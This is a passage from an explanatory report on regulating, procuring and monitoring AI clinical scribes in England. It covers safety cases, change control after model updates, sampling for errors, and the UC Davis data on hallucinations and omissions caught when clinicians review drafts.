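| Who | What they have to do |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Write a clinical safety case under a standard called DCB0129, and explain how it monitors performance |
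| Hospital or practice | Write its own safety case under DCB0160, keep a log of hazards, and ask the supplier for evidence on errors and omissions |
| Clinician | Review and approve the output before anyone acts on it |

The guidance sets no maximum error rate. Under it, buyers should find out what evidence a supplier has, including whether clinicians have checked its rates of errors and omissions, but it doesn't specify a unit for counting errors or a standard for reviewing them. Error rates depend heavily on both, as the audit of three commercial scribes showed, so a buyer comparing two suppliers should ask them to use the same definition of an error and the same recordings.

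Participants in the MHRA's workshop suggested that manufacturers publish their systems' hallucination and omission rates and the conditions that make errors more likely. They proposed doing this in a model card, a short document that describes an AI system's performance and limits. These suggestions were not official policy.

NHS England also keeps a list of suppliers for buyers to consult, the *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. To join, a company declares that it meets the requirements and submits documents, including one on performance and monitoring. Staff check that the application is complete, but they don't test the scribe, and NHS England doesn't endorse the listed products.

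In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use scribes argue that the Ontario audit's most important finding was that the agency relied on vendor information nobody had independently verified. An English hospital that treated a place on the registry as proof of accuracy would make the same mistake.

When the MHRA published its guidance in July, it and NHS England also wrote to hospital leaders. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) asks boards to make sure staff know the output may be wrong, incident reporting is clear, and contracts let the hospital monitor performance and deal with problems, including when the supplier updates the AI model. For a scribe that isn't a medical device, the contract may be the hospital's best way to get this information.

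### After an update and during use

An update can invalidate earlier test results, so new versions should have to meet the same acceptance limits. In Phase 2 of the Airlock, NHS England tested a plan for this on Safe Summarisation, its tool for discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. Each type of change requires its own evidence and a person's approval. A change cannot go ahead if the new version misses a threshold on a measure such as hallucinations or completeness.

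Monitoring between updates uses the same measures, so staff can compare a new version with the one already in use. The MHRA reports that clinicians still needed to calibrate automated measures, and that a model judge was not enough on its own.

Regulators call such an arrangement a predetermined change control plan. Draft UK regulations published in 2026 include these plans, but only for devices that an outside approval body has to assess. This excludes Class I devices and scribes that aren't devices. A hospital that wants the same protection for an ordinary scribe has to write it into the contract.

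Tests before release can also give different results from real use. Tortus tested two safeguards in simulation and in real consultations. The safeguard that removes hallucinated content worked in both. The safeguard against attempts to manipulate the model through its instructions reduced out-of-scope content in simulation but made no significant difference in real use, because real clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the model. The fall from 39% to 20% in real notes therefore probably came mostly from removing hallucinated content.

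NHS England tells hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer. Small monthly samples can miss a large rise in errors. Suppose major errors double from 1% of notes to 2%, and staff check 100 notes a month. They would expect to find two errors instead of one, but in about 40% of months they would find one or none. Combining several months of results would make the change easier to detect, but would also delay its detection. Staff with limited time would do better to check more of the notes in which an error would be most dangerous, such as those with new prescriptions, as long as they report those results separately.

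An average can also hide poor performance for some patients. NHS England warns that scribes may work less well with some accents, for people who speak English as a second language, and for people with speech disorders. If 5% of patients are in these groups, and the error rate is 10% in their notes and 1% in everyone else's, the overall rate is only 1.45%. A hospital needs to sample these patients' notes separately to find the problem.

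Delegates at the MHRA's Phase 2 workshop pointed out that a low error rate can still put many patients at risk when a product is widely used. Kaiser Permanente is one of the largest American health systems to adopt an AI scribe. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes two key parts of its rollout: a 10-week pilot in early 2024 and a system for feeding back quality problems.

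### What clinicians catch before they sign

Nearly all of these arrangements assume that a clinician will read the draft and correct it. A pilot at UC Davis Health in California shows how much there can be to correct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

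| Type of error | Notes affected | Rated serious (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information included wrongly or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The 23 serious errors in the last column came from 19 notes, or 5.3% of those assessed (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 8%). One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

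The true share could be higher, because the physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They were also volunteers, most of them assessed fewer notes than the 20 requested, and each judged severity in their own way. But they had been in the room and usually assessed the draft on the same day, so they had a better chance than an outside reviewer of noticing an omission.

The pilot doesn't show how many errors remained after the physicians signed. Of the 960 notes with data on editing, 143 (14.9%) had no changes. Physicians may have read these notes and found nothing to correct, since they found no problem in 68% of the drafts they assessed. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, and differences in style probably explain some of that gap.

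There are good reasons to rely on clinician sign-off. The clinician knows things that aren't in the transcript, such as whether they examined the patient's knee, and can correct an error before it enters the record. Clinicians are already responsible for the notes they write themselves, which also contain mistakes. The UC Davis physicians found serious errors when they looked for them. Recording their assessment of a draft took a median of 38 seconds, though that doesn't include all the time they spent reading it.

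The evidence on ordinary review is less encouraging, since physicians missed most of the planted errors in the earlier experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients. Clinicians may do better with notes of their own consultations because they remember what happened. But a busy doctor may not sign the note until hours later, when they may remember less.

Review may also get worse as the scribe gets better. Tortus's scribe reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, and participants in an Airlock workshop expected users to check less carefully as they came to trust such a product. The MHRA therefore advises against treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard. This was the judgement of people at a workshop, and Phase 2 didn't measure a decline, but the possible effect is large. In this example, the first scribe has the serious-error rate from UC Davis, and the other figures are invented:

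| Per 10,000 notes | First scribe | Improved scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 530 | 100 |
| Share that clinicians catch | 90% | 33% |
| Signed notes with a serious error | 53 | 67 |

The improved scribe makes less than a fifth as many serious errors as before, but more of them reach the record because clinicians have stopped checking closely. In a safety case based on clinicians always catching 90% of serious errors, the estimate would be only 10 reaching the record.

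The Auditor General recommended making users confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether this is feasible. This step would make responsibility clearer, but it wouldn't make errors easier to see, and a doctor could complete it without reading the note. The Royal College of Physicians worries that, without device regulation, responsibility for a scribe's mistakes will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals.

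Hospitals can look for signs that clinicians are reviewing drafts less carefully. Participants in the Airlock workshops suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on a draft and how much they change. Taylor recommends tracking the shares of notes that go unedited and that need heavy editing. These measures are indirect, because fewer edits could mean better drafts or less careful reading.

A more direct check is to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings and count the serious errors that remain. This measures the scribe and the clinician together, which is closer to the risk the patient faces. The check is possible only if the recording or transcript still exists, so before signing the contract, a hospital needs to settle how long the supplier will keep them.
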